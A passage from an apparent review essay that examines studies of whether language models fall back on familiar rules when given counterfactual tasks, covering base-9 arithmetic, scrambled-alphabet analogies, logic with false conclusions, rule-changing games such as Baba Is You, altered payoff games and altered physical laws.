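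They also see memorization in what happened with longer sums. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Memorized answers, they argue, would be less sensitive to length. However, there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored most of the answers. A procedure that is reliable in base 10 and unreliable in base 9 would produce much the same pattern. If every digit carries the same independent risk of error, then doubling the number of digits squares the accuracy:

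0.386² ≈ 0.149 in base 9, and 0.982² ≈ 0.964 in base 10.

Accuracy in base 9 almost exactly matched the prediction, and accuracy in base 10 was lower than predicted. The calculation is crude, and accuracy in bases 8, 11 and 16 fell well below the square, but the slower decline in base 10 still isn't good evidence of memorized sums.

An accuracy score also doesn't separate reversion from other mistakes. On the spatial task, however, GPT-4 scored below chance. When Wu and colleagues rotated the directions by 180 degrees, it placed all the objects correctly in only 9% of rooms, while random guessing would get about 17%. Confusion alone should produce a score near chance, so the lower score suggests a systematic error. The obvious candidate is that GPT-4 often kept to the usual directions.

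### Scrambled alphabets

A dispute over letter puzzles raises the same question and includes human results for comparison. In one such puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one place forward in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better on most types of these puzzles than the average of 57 undergraduates. They concluded that it seemed able to reason by analogy.

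Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suggested that GPT-3 might be relying on similar puzzles in its training data, and tested it on the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. One such alphabet begins x y l k w b f z and later contains q a h v g. If q a h v becomes q a h g, then k w b f should become k w b z, since z comes after f. A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer k w b g. GPT-3 did worse with the scrambled alphabets.

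Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this on a larger scale. They made 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others that used symbols instead of letters. They gave the puzzles to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On simple puzzles, people still did well with the new alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On complex puzzles the contrast was smaller, because people and models did badly even with the ordinary alphabet. The models generally passed a comprehension check that asked which letter came before or after a given one.

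The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they accept that GPT-4 does worse than people on scrambled alphabets but attribute this to difficulty with counting. To solve the puzzle, a model has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting items in lists. A model could therefore understand the analogy and still get the letter wrong.

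To test this, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code. It then did about as well as people, solving 70 of 120 puzzles. It used the code only to look up positions, which nobody had told it to do. Of its errors, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors. For example, it might swap the second and fourth letters where the intended rule was to sort the letters, which gives the same result in the first half of the puzzle but not in the second. The results were almost the same with an alphabet invented for the study, so GPT-4 had probably not seen the answers in training.

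But the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning first, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. One detail suggests that counting helped. In ten of the puzzles, the version with code had to extend a sequence by jumping two places. It solved only one of them, which was also the only one where it used code to measure the jump. Ten puzzles aren't many, but the comparison is useful because the model could reason at length in all of them.

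Lewis and Mitchell have two further results that don't fit the counting explanation very well. If a model can say which letter comes after f in the new alphabet, as the comprehension check suggests, then a puzzle that moves one letter by one place shouldn't need much more counting. They also tested puzzles in which the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits. Moving the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner made no difference to people, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply. There is no scrambled list to count through in that case. (Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either group, so unfamiliar symbols alone weren't the problem.)

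Counting therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Whoever is right about analogy, the harness can matter a lot, since GPT-4 fell well short of people until it was given a code tool, and then matched them.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Logic problems offer a better way to deal with the objection that changed tasks are harder, because a researcher can change the facts in an argument and keep its form. For example, the argument "all Siamese are cats, all cats are felines, so all Siamese are felines" can be changed to "all felines are cats, all cats are Siamese, so all felines are Siamese". Both arguments are valid and need the same steps, but only the second contradicts common knowledge.

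Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, generated 1,800 problems from nested categories like these, using nine forms of argument and chains of different lengths. They balanced the set so that valid and invalid arguments each had both true and false conclusions. They then tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on these problems and five existing datasets. They instructed the models to reason only from the premises, whether or not the premises were true. On average, the models were right 72% of the time when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted.

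The gap stayed about the same when Joishy and colleagues added more steps to the chain. The conflict with common knowledge therefore seems to hurt performance regardless of the chain's length. If counterfactual problems were just more work for a model, the gap would probably grow as the chain got longer.

But the gap depended heavily on the form of the argument. It was minimal for "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", but exceeded 30 points for "P or Q; not P; therefore Q" and for the destructive dilemma, "if P then Q; if R then S; not Q or not S; therefore not P or not R". Both of these contain a negation, and the models scored lower on arguments with negation in general, at 73% against 84% on the rest. So difficulty does matter, because it increases the influence of the default world. When a model is less reliable at the logic, it presumably relies more on whether the conclusion sounds true.

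The 14-point gap was measured only on valid arguments. A model that tends to accept arguments for true conclusions and reject arguments for false ones will lose marks on a valid argument that felines are Siamese. But the same habit will help it reject an *invalid* argument for that conclusion. The gap is therefore best read as a measure of bias towards the default world, not as evidence that the models reason 14 points worse whenever the facts are strange. Psychologists call the same tendency in people belief bias.

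Joishy and colleagues halved this gap, to 7 points, by asking the model whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed. The change also raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The extra question doesn't help with the logic, so at least part of the original gap came from models that could do the reasoning but didn't keep it separate from what they knew. This result comes much closer to showing reversion than the arithmetic scores can.

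### Models trained to reason

Since 2023, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to make models better at working through problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes models rely less on familiar answers. They used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models on a collection of competition mathematics problems, then took problems from the same collection and replaced a mathematical rule in each with a false one. One problem put addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 would equal 20 instead of 14. They counted an answer as correct only if the model applied the new rule.

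The larger model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the changed ones. The smaller one, with 3 billion, fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the changed problems. Three PhD students checked a sample of 50 and judged about 95% of them solvable, so unsolvable problems don't explain most of the drop.

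Chen and colleagues take the result as proof that the models recite. In the problem about the order of operations, the model does ignore the new rule in its written reasoning and use the standard one. This is one clear case of reversion, but the scores don't show how many other errors were like it. Some may have occurred because a false rule can make a problem messier than the original. The scores also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the failure. Testing that would require comparing the trained models with the same models before training, on the same changed problems.

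A finding in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that low scores on changed rules can also come from too little effort. The paper studied small models that had learned to reason by imitating the output of two larger ones, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The small models sometimes go straight to an answer and sometimes backtrack, checking earlier steps and trying alternatives. The first word of the response largely determines which they do. "Okay" tends to lead to backtracking, and "To" leads to a short, direct solution.

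The researchers asked the models questions such as what 6 + 3 is in base 7 (the answer is 12). By default, the models mostly answered without reasoning first. Forcing the response to begin with a word like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. By contrast, on questions such as the capital of France, the models tended to reason at length and did better when made to answer briefly.

A person meeting base 7 for the first time would slow down, but these models answered base-7 questions quickly and deliberated over the capital of France. Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of style depended more on irrelevant wording than on what the problem needed. The models' ordinary scores also underestimated what they could do, since the forced first word added no information about base 7. As with the flagging question in the logic experiments, the models had the ability but needed a prompt to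 use it.

All of these results come from old or small models. GPT-4's 23.4% in base 9 is from March 2023, so it doesn't show how well language models perform at the end of 2026. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several later models on the changed-base arithmetic, one of its 11 datasets. GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 for the final outcome, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4 and Llama 4 Scout 52.4.

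GPT-5's 82.7 cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's scores to judge progress, because the two tests measure different things. Yang, Yang and colleagues split each problem into stages and supplied the correct results of the earlier stages before asking for the outcome. They also scored answers with F1, which combines how much of a model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. Wu and colleagues counted only fully correct sums. Measuring how much of the 2023 gap remains would require giving a current model both the base-10 and the base-9 sums under the same conditions, and checking whether its wrong answers match the results of ordinary base-10 addition.

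## Games whose stated rules contradict common sense

Some games have stated rules that contradict common knowledge about things like walls or lava. A model has to act on these rules over many moves rather than answer a single question.

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, players make rules by lining up three movable word blocks, which are a noun, IS and a property. BABA IS YOU means the player controls a small animal called Baba, and FLAG IS WIN means the player wins by reaching the flag. A rule stops applying when the player pushes one of its blocks out of line.

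*Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) describes a short level in a simplified version of the game. A wall divides the board, and the rule WALL IS STOP is active. The board also has a door, a loose DOOR block, and the blocks IS WIN, which have no noun in front of them, so at first nothing counts as winning. The player first pushes one block of WALL IS STOP out of line, which makes the wall passable. A player who assumes that walls are always solid won't get past this step. The player then pushes DOOR in front of IS WIN and steps onto the door to win.

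Models from 2024 were bad at this. Cloos and colleagues showed ten solved boards to GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5, then asked for a plan for a new one. On the hardest levels, the plans were right 15% to 20% of the time. Accuracy also fell when a wall crossed the board but WALL IS STOP was already broken, so the wall blocked nothing. This could be reversion, but Cloos and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater number of irrelevant blocks on these boards.

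### Rules in words and rules in code

In BabaBench, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the rules agree with common sense in Tier 1 and contradict it in Tier 2, as in LAVA IS SAFE. In Tier 3, the player has to change the rules during the level. Xu and colleagues are testing for semantic inertia, their term for reversion caused by what a model has learned about a word such as "wall".

They first measured it without having the models play. They prepared 45 board positions and marked two moves in each, one that the active rules require and one that common sense suggests, such as a detour around harmless lava. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to these moves as its next word:

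ΔP = P(logic-driven move) − P(prior-driven move)

A model that gives probability 0.2 to crossing the lava and 0.5 to the detour scores −0.3. A negative score means the model gives more probability to the action that fits the default world.

Each position came in two forms. One gave the rules in plain sentences. The other gave them as code, with "Wall" set to "You", and asked which move was valid according to a transition function, which is a function that takes a board and a move and returns the next board. These are the average scores:

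| Model | Parameters | Rules in words | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen | 0.6 billion | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | 8 billion | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | −0.157 | 0.223 |
| Llama-3 | 70 billion | −0.183 | 0.290 |

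In all three families, larger models scored lower when the rules were in words and higher when they were in code. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary sentences trigger what a model has learned about walls, and larger models have learned it more thoroughly. In code, "wall" is just a name for whatever the program assigns to it. If they are right, the models can reason about the strange rule, but ordinary wording interferes with that reasoning.

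The result for Llama-3-70B supports part of this, since the model favoured the right move when it was given the rules as code. It is less clear whether the associations of the word "wall" caused its errors, because the code version also contains the word and asks a more precise question. A better test would keep the plain sentences and replace "wall" with an invented word. Xu and colleagues swapped some names, such as Baba and rock, and found the same trends, but "rock" has associations of its own.

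### Do larger models do worse?

On rules given in words, larger models scored lower than smaller ones without exception, a pattern called inverse scaling, but the scores are hard to interpret. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored highest in the table, though it is unlikely to have understood the puzzles better than Llama-3-70B did in either form. Even the smallest Pythia model scored above zero. The small models may have favoured the right moves for reasons unrelated to the rules, and part of the decline may come from larger models losing that accidental advantage. A comprehension check, such as asking which object the player controls, would have helped to settle this.

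The Qwen models also stayed above zero at every size, so even the largest favoured the move that the rules required. For Llama-3, the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters changed the score by only 0.026, which could easily be chance with 45 positions. ΔP also doesn't separate a model's preference from its confidence. An unsure model spreads its probability evenly and scores near zero, so the Llama models may have had the same wrong preference at every size, with only their confidence increasing.

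Because ΔP uses the very next word, it leaves no room for reasoning, and Xu and colleagues applied it only to these older open models. They did let reasoning models play full levels, though. These are some of the success rates, as percentages:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, step by step | 13.3 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 28.9 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
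| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

The larger Qwen model did better here than the smaller one, solving nine of the 45 Tier 2 levels to the smaller model's three. When the models wrote a program to choose the moves, the larger one solved 24 and the smaller one five. The larger model also lost a smaller share of its successes from Tier 1 to Tier 2. This is only one pair of models, but it is the only comparison in actual play between model sizes in the same family, and it goes against inverse scaling. Xu and colleagues say that GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3-70B hardly improved on their smaller counterparts, but they report no play results for smaller versions of either. GPT-OSS-120B solved only four of the ordinary levels when it planned its moves directly, so its single success in Tier 2 is weak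 evidence of how it handles strange rules.

The better evidence that contradictory rules cause trouble is that Gemini fell from 28 solved levels to 6, and Claude from 26 to 6. People fell only from 43 to 37, so harder puzzles probably don't explain the whole drop. Both models wrote more reasoning in Tier 2, but this evidently didn't remove the problem.

Still, a model that lost a level hadn't necessarily reverted to common sense. The models had to write out every move without seeing any results, so a single mistake could lose the level. In a sample of its reasoning about a level with ROCK IS YOU, Gemini correctly worked out that the player had lost control of Baba and had to bring a rock to the flag. DeepSeek ran into its length limit in Tier 2, which may have cut off some of its answers. Oddly, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each solved exactly six Tier 2 levels directly and 14 by writing a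 program, while the older Qwen2.5-72B solved 24 with a program. Something about the levels or the set-up, other than common sense, may have held the newer models back.

Studies of other tasks suggest inverse scaling is real but limited. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it in 4% to 11% of the problems in several standard benchmarks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases of it in open models that read both images and text. When both models had to reason step by step, the larger one still did clearly worse in 96 cases but did better in 101.

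Newer models are also much better at the real game. In May 2026, *Baba is Agent* gave several models one attempt at each of eight levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 seven and Claude Opus 4.7 five. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that two later models went further. In a follow-up, Quesma found that Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash could solve every level in the first set within three tries.

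These models played through a harness and could try things out, which BabaBench didn't allow. In an August update, Quesma (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 27B did badly because it tried to solve levels in one go without exploring the board. The lack of feedback may therefore have caused some of the failures on BabaBench. But the real game has no matched sets of sensible and absurd rules, and its solutions are easy to find online. Success there shows that a model can handle rules that move, but not whether absurd rules still make it perform worse.

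### Training on opposite rules

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to train a model to turn the rules on the board into a short Python program that simulates one move. A conventional search program then tries out moves in the simulation until it finds a way to win. If the rules change during play, the model writes a new simulation. (The rules are always visible on the board, so this is easier than writing a program for rules that the agent has to discover.)

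The training examples come in pairs with the same map and opposite rules. In one, WALL IS STOP and the correct program makes walls block movement. In the other, WALL IS PASS and the correct program lets the player through. Training minimises

L = −log P(c⁺ | v, r⁺) − λ log P(c⁻ | v, r⁻)

where v is the map, r⁺ and c⁺ are the usual rule and its program, and r⁻ and c⁻ are the opposite rule and its program. Xu and colleagues set λ to 2, so the strange rule counts double. A model that writes its program from the look of the map alone will get one of each pair wrong. It can only do well on both by reading the rule.

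Qwen2.5-7B, trained on about 600 paired examples and used with the search program, solved 93.3% of levels in Tier 1, 75.6% in Tier 2 and 62.0% in Tier 3. A version with ordinary training and the same search program solved 88.9%, 60.0% and 48.0%. With paired training, the model solved two more levels in Tier 1 and seven more in Tier 2, where the pairing should help most. Some of that gain may come from the double weight on strange rules rather than from the pairing.

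The trained model also beat Gemini and Claude by a wide margin, but that comparison is less fair because it was trained on levels from the same benchmark and used a search program for planning. It solved 72.4% of levels with rules that were missing from its training, such as WALL IS MELT and WATER IS PUSH, compared with 76.4% of levels with familiar rules, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of exceptions.

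### Games with altered payoffs

A game can also look familiar while a change in its payoffs alters which choice is sensible. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are the points that a player receives in each round:

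| | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only this player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Changed payoffs | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. The changed payoffs are those of another well-known game, the Stag Hunt, where it pays to match the other player. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is better when

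6q + (1 − q) > 4q + 2(1 − q), or q > 1/3.

A player with no idea what the other will do should therefore cooperate.

In a second variant, Georgousis and colleagues kept the original payoffs but renamed the moves "Stag" and "Hare", and in a third they changed both. The models were several versions of Claude Sonnet from 3.5 to 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Each model played 16 rounds against a copy of itself or a simple program, such as one that always defects in the original game. Georgousis and colleagues recorded each model's points, how often it cooperated, and how soon it began to do at least as well as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds.

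Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama almost always earned the maximum of 96 points against copies of themselves under the changed payoffs. Georgousis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had adapted to the new incentives. But they had already cooperated in every round of the original game, and doing the same under the changed payoffs would also earn 96 points. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which three language models cooperated at least as much as a typical person in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the models here may cooperate out of habit.

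Models that defected in the original game are more informative. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode never cooperated with its copy under the original payoffs, but it cooperated in about 60% of rounds under the new ones. The results varied widely between games, but the increase looks like a response to the payoffs. DeepSeek R1's cooperation rose only from about 10% to 20%, so it missed most of the points it could have earned. It may not have noticed that the incentives had changed, or it may have expected its copy to defect, in which case defecting was the right choice. Georgousis and colleagues didn't ask the models what they expected, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is correct.

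Georgousis and colleagues seem to have swapped the results for the new names with those for the joint change. In the set labelled as a change of names only, pairs of copies earn 96 points each, or 12 points a round between them, but two players can earn at most eight a round under the original payoffs. If the sets are swapped back, the new names made little difference to most of the models. Claude 3.5, for example, still defected against the program that always defects, even though its moves now had names from a game about cooperation. Mistral Large cooperated less with its copies once the move was no longer called "Cooperate", so the word may have influenced it.

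Georgousis and colleagues tested models on two altered versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors. One reversed which move beats which, and the other tripled the stakes when Rock meets Paper. The later Claude models handled the reversal fairly well, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 became more erratic. The tripled stakes caused more trouble, and many models kept choosing each move about a third of the time.

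Playing each move a third of the time is the best strategy in the ordinary game but not in the changed one. The mix that no opponent can exploit is now one part Rock, one part Paper and three parts Scissors, because Scissors beats Paper, whose win over Rock is now worth the most. Georgousis and colleagues instead expected a shift towards the moves with higher rewards. Against an opponent who still chooses each move equally often, the best reply is Paper, which earns (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67 points a round. A player who chooses equally can therefore be exploited by a good opponent, and misses the chance to exploit an opponent who does the same. This mistake doesn't show in the average score when a model plays a copy of itself, because one player's gain is the other's loss and the average is always zero.

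If a model plays a changed game in its usual way, that suggests it has reverted to the familiar rules, but what it writes about the game can be clearer evidence. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to mistake every game it was given for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including games with different incentives. GPT-4 still sometimes cooperated when the actual payoffs justified it, so a model can misname a game and still choose a sensible move.

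## Finding altered physical laws by experiment

In Baba Is You, the changed rules are always visible on the board. Researchers can test a model on hidden rules by simulating or describing a world with a different physical law and asking the model to find it. The model is at least told that there is a law to find, unlike in LongChang, the simulated room of balls and boxes.

A model that fails may have reverted to the textbook law, but it may also have chosen uninformative experiments, misread the results, or described the right law and then written faulty code for it.

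### Changing one part of an equation

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) made nine altered versions of each of 12 well-known laws, including those for gravity, radioactive decay and the speed of sound. They changed operators, for example from multiplication to addition, or numbers such as exponents.

Coulomb's law, for instance, gives the force between two electric charges, q₁ and q₂, at a distance r:

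F = k q₁q₂ / r²

One altered version is

F = k′ q₁q₂ / r³

Both sides of an equation must have the same units. In the original equation, k is in N·m²/C² (newtons times square metres per square coulomb), so the metres and coulombs cancel and leave newtons, the unit of force. With r³ in the equation, the same k would leave newtons per metre. Zheng and colleagues therefore give k′ the units N·m³/C², so that the result is in newtons again. Every law in the set has a constant whose units can be adjusted in this way.

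Two measurements are enough to tell these laws apart. The model keeps the charges fixed and measures the force at some distance, then at twice that distance. An inverse-square force falls to 1/4 of its first value and an inverse-cube force to 1/8. In general the ratio is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the exponent. The constant and the charges cancel out, so the model doesn't need to know them. This assumes that the force depends on some power of the distance, which a third measurement can check. At three times the distance, an inverse-cube force should fall to 1/27 of its first value.

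In another altered version, F = k′ q₁q₂(q₁ + q₂) / r², the force depends on distance in the usual way but on the charges differently. If both charges start at 1, doubling one of them raises q₁q₂(q₁ + q₂) from 2 to 6, so the force triples instead of doubling. A model that varied only the distance would find an inverse-square law and might conclude that nothing had changed.

Some of the altered laws would be very odd in a real universe. In one, the heat needed to warm an object grows without limit as the temperature change shrinks towards zero.

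The 108 altered laws come in three levels of difficulty. Easy laws are one or two changes away from the original, and medium and hard laws add more. Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks in 12 domains. In the simplest setting, the model experiments on the law directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system. For example, to find the law for the speed of sound, the model may have to choose a gas, its temperature and the distance to a wall. It then learns only how long an echo takes to return. The prompt explains the rest of the system, such as the sound travelling to the wall and back. The model has up to ten rounds of experiments.

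Of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best. It found 75.9% of the laws on average over four runs. These are its percentages for each kind of task:

| | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on its own | 90.3 | 90.3 | 87.5 |
| Simple system | 92.4 | 81.9 | 64.6 |
| Complex system | 72.9 | 63.2 | 40.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65.4% of the laws overall and 16.7% of the hard laws in complex systems. No other model found as many as 6% of those hard laws. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, found only 5.8% of the laws overall.

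The same altered laws appear in every row of the table. GPT-5 found 87.5% of the hard laws when they stood on their own, so familiarity with the original law usually didn't prevent it from finding the altered one. The fall to 40.3% comes from the system around the law, and reversion to the familiar law doesn't explain it very well. Reversion may still contribute, since the logic experiments suggested that models rely more on prior knowledge when the reasoning gets harder.

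The columns are harder to interpret because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the harder laws are both further from the originals and more complicated. The set also has no unaltered laws, so the scores can't show how much the alteration itself lowers performance.

A correct answer must have exactly the right form, though the value of the constant doesn't matter. An exponent of 2.02 counts as wrong if the true exponent is 2. Several of the hard laws have an exponent of e (about 2.718), so a model that rounded it to 2.7 would fail even though its predictions were nearly right. Zheng and colleagues also added random noise to the measurements for GPT-5 mini. Even the smallest amount, 0.0001, cut its accuracy by 12% to 16%. As the noise grew, accuracy kept falling but the errors in its predictions stayed fairly stable, so GPT-5 mini was presumably submitting formulas close to the right one rather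 than the textbook law.

Every model also did the tasks with a tool for running Python code. The tool helped the weaker models. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 5.8% to 18.9%. But all six models that scored above 40% without the tool did worse with it. GPT-5's drop of less than three points may be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. In the scrambled-alphabet puzzles, by contrast, a code tool brought GPT-4 up to human level.

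Zheng and colleagues suggest that the stronger models used the tool to fit formulas to their data and then settled for one that fitted fairly well. After Gemini 2.5 Flash got the tool, phrases like "What if" and "Alternatively" became rarer in its reasoning relative to words like "Confirm", and it wrote only about half as much. Zheng and colleagues say this evidence is correlational, and they could examine the reasoning of only two models. Still, a model that stops looking too early will often end up with the wrong law, whether or not that law is the familiar one.

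### Hiding what the variables mean

A model that experiments on variables named "charge" and "distance" can already make a good guess at the law. In *PHYSGYM*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) measured how much such knowledge helps by using 97 physics problems with ordinary laws and varying only what they told the model about them.

At the first level, the model gets a description of the situation and the names and meanings of all the variables. At the second, the description of the situation goes. At the third, the meanings of the variables go too, and at the fourth, even their names, so that m for mass might become var_1. The model can run up to 100 experiments and can ask once whether its formula is right. These are the percentages of problems that each model solved:

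| | Everything given | No situation | No meanings | No names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

Removing all of this information roughly halved every model's success rate. At the first level, where everything is given, a model can in principle derive the answer without experiments, so the first column partly measures ordinary problem-solving. Gemini and o4-mini solved some of the hardest problems, those with ten or more variables, at this level but none at the others.

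The two reasoning models, Gemini and o4-mini, ran more experiments when they had less information. In the problems it solved, Gemini ran an average of 10.6 experiments at the first level and 20.6 at the fourth, still far below the limit of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which didn't use extended reasoning, ran about 11 at the fourth level, fewer than at the second or third.

On some problems, however, a model succeeded with less information but failed with more. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't use their knowledge consistently. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of these cases.

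Because these laws are real, familiar names can only point the model toward the right answer, but the same names would mislead it if the law were altered. Researchers could test for reversion fairly directly by combining the two designs and giving a model the same altered law twice, once with ordinary names and once with meaningless ones. If the model did better with the meaningless names, the ordinary ones must have been misleading it.

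### Universes with hidden structure

*DiscoverPhysics*, published by Wiemann, Smith and colleagues in May 2026, goes further than changing known equations. One of its 22 worlds has a force that alternates between attraction and repulsion. Another has a constant drift in one direction, and a third has ten invisible objects whose gravity affects everything else.

An agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. It passes a world if its program predicts new trajectories with an error below 10% and a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gives its written explanation at least nine points out of ten. With five attempts per world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds at least once and GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%. The other nine models each passed at most 9.1%. In a single attempt, Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%.

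Of the two leading models, GPT-5.5 gave the better explanations with two, four or eight rounds. These didn't noticeably improve after four rounds, though its predictions kept getting more accurate. Opus 4.7 started out worse, but its explanations and predictions both improved all the way to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then adjust the numbers in it, while Opus 4.7 is more likely to revise the law itself.

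Two of Opus 4.7's runs in the switching world show how much the result depends on the choice of experiments. In one, it noticed that the particles' speeds were oscillating, measured them over much longer periods and found the pattern. In the other, it guessed early on that the force was constant in time and weakened in proportion to distance. It then ran shorter and shorter experiments, which all seemed to confirm its guess because the switching was too slow to show up in them.

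Wiemann and colleagues also examined the 50 runs in which either model failed to predict the trajectories in the 11 worlds they have made public. Opus 4.7 sorted these runs, 30 of which were its own, by main cause, so the categories are only a rough guide.

| Main cause | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program failed when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
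| Experiments couldn't separate rival theories | 8 | 1 |
| Code didn't match the model's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped too early | 3 | 0 |

Not all of the 15 runs in the first row fit reversion, though they are the most obvious candidates. In the world with invisible objects, GPT-5.5 sometimes wrongly explained the extra pull with a spring-like force towards the centre, which isn't textbook gravity. Opus 4.7 instead attributed the extra pull to stronger attraction from the visible objects. In one run, it measured accelerations 6.7 times as large as the visible objects could explain, and blamed noise and chaotic motion. This looks more like reversion, because Opus 4.7 kept the usual assumption that everything with gravity is visible, despite evidence against it.

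Models also failed in a public world close to ordinary physics, which has a simple inverse-square attraction. Four of GPT-5.5's five attempts there found the right force but failed because their programs went wrong when a particle flew straight through the centre.

A familiar-looking law can be correct in a world with changed rules. In a world with an unusual equation for its force field, Qwen3.5 submitted a plain inverse-square force. The judge gave it five points out of ten, partly for assuming an ordinary law, yet its predictions were almost perfect. These worlds are two-dimensional, and ordinary gravity in two dimensions weakens as 1/r. One version of the unusual equation gives a force of exactly 1/(2πr²), and its constant, 1/(2π), is about 0.16, which matches Qwen3.5's estimate. Qwen3.5 had probably found the right force and missed only the theory behind it, so it would probably be a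 mistake to count its answer as reversion just because it looked familiar.

Scores on this test can rise quickly. GPT-5.4 passed 4.5% of the worlds in five attempts, and its successor GPT-5.5 passed eight times as many. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models that Zheng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested are older still, so none of these scores measures what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

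### Theories from plain descriptions

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, published in July 2026, Dong Zhang doesn't let the models run experiments. They read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in a world and have to build a theory from them in four stages:

1. Induction: the model proposes rules that explain all the descriptions.
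2. Formulation: it restates the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
3. Prediction: it uses the restated rules to predict what happens in new situations.
4. Review: it looks for mistakes in its own earlier answers.

Each stage is a new conversation in which the model sees earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. To pass a trial, the model must pass the first three stages, including every prediction. In two of the three worlds, the model's rules must also be well organised. The review doesn't affect the result.

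In the first world, force sets speed, so F = mv. A block reaches full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster than light ones and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. This theory appears often in models' training text, mostly as an example of a mistake. In the third, which Zhang calls Decay World, every measurable quantity in an isolated system shrinks by 1% a second. A spring's swings get smaller, hot water cools even in a perfectly insulated chamber, and orbits shrink.

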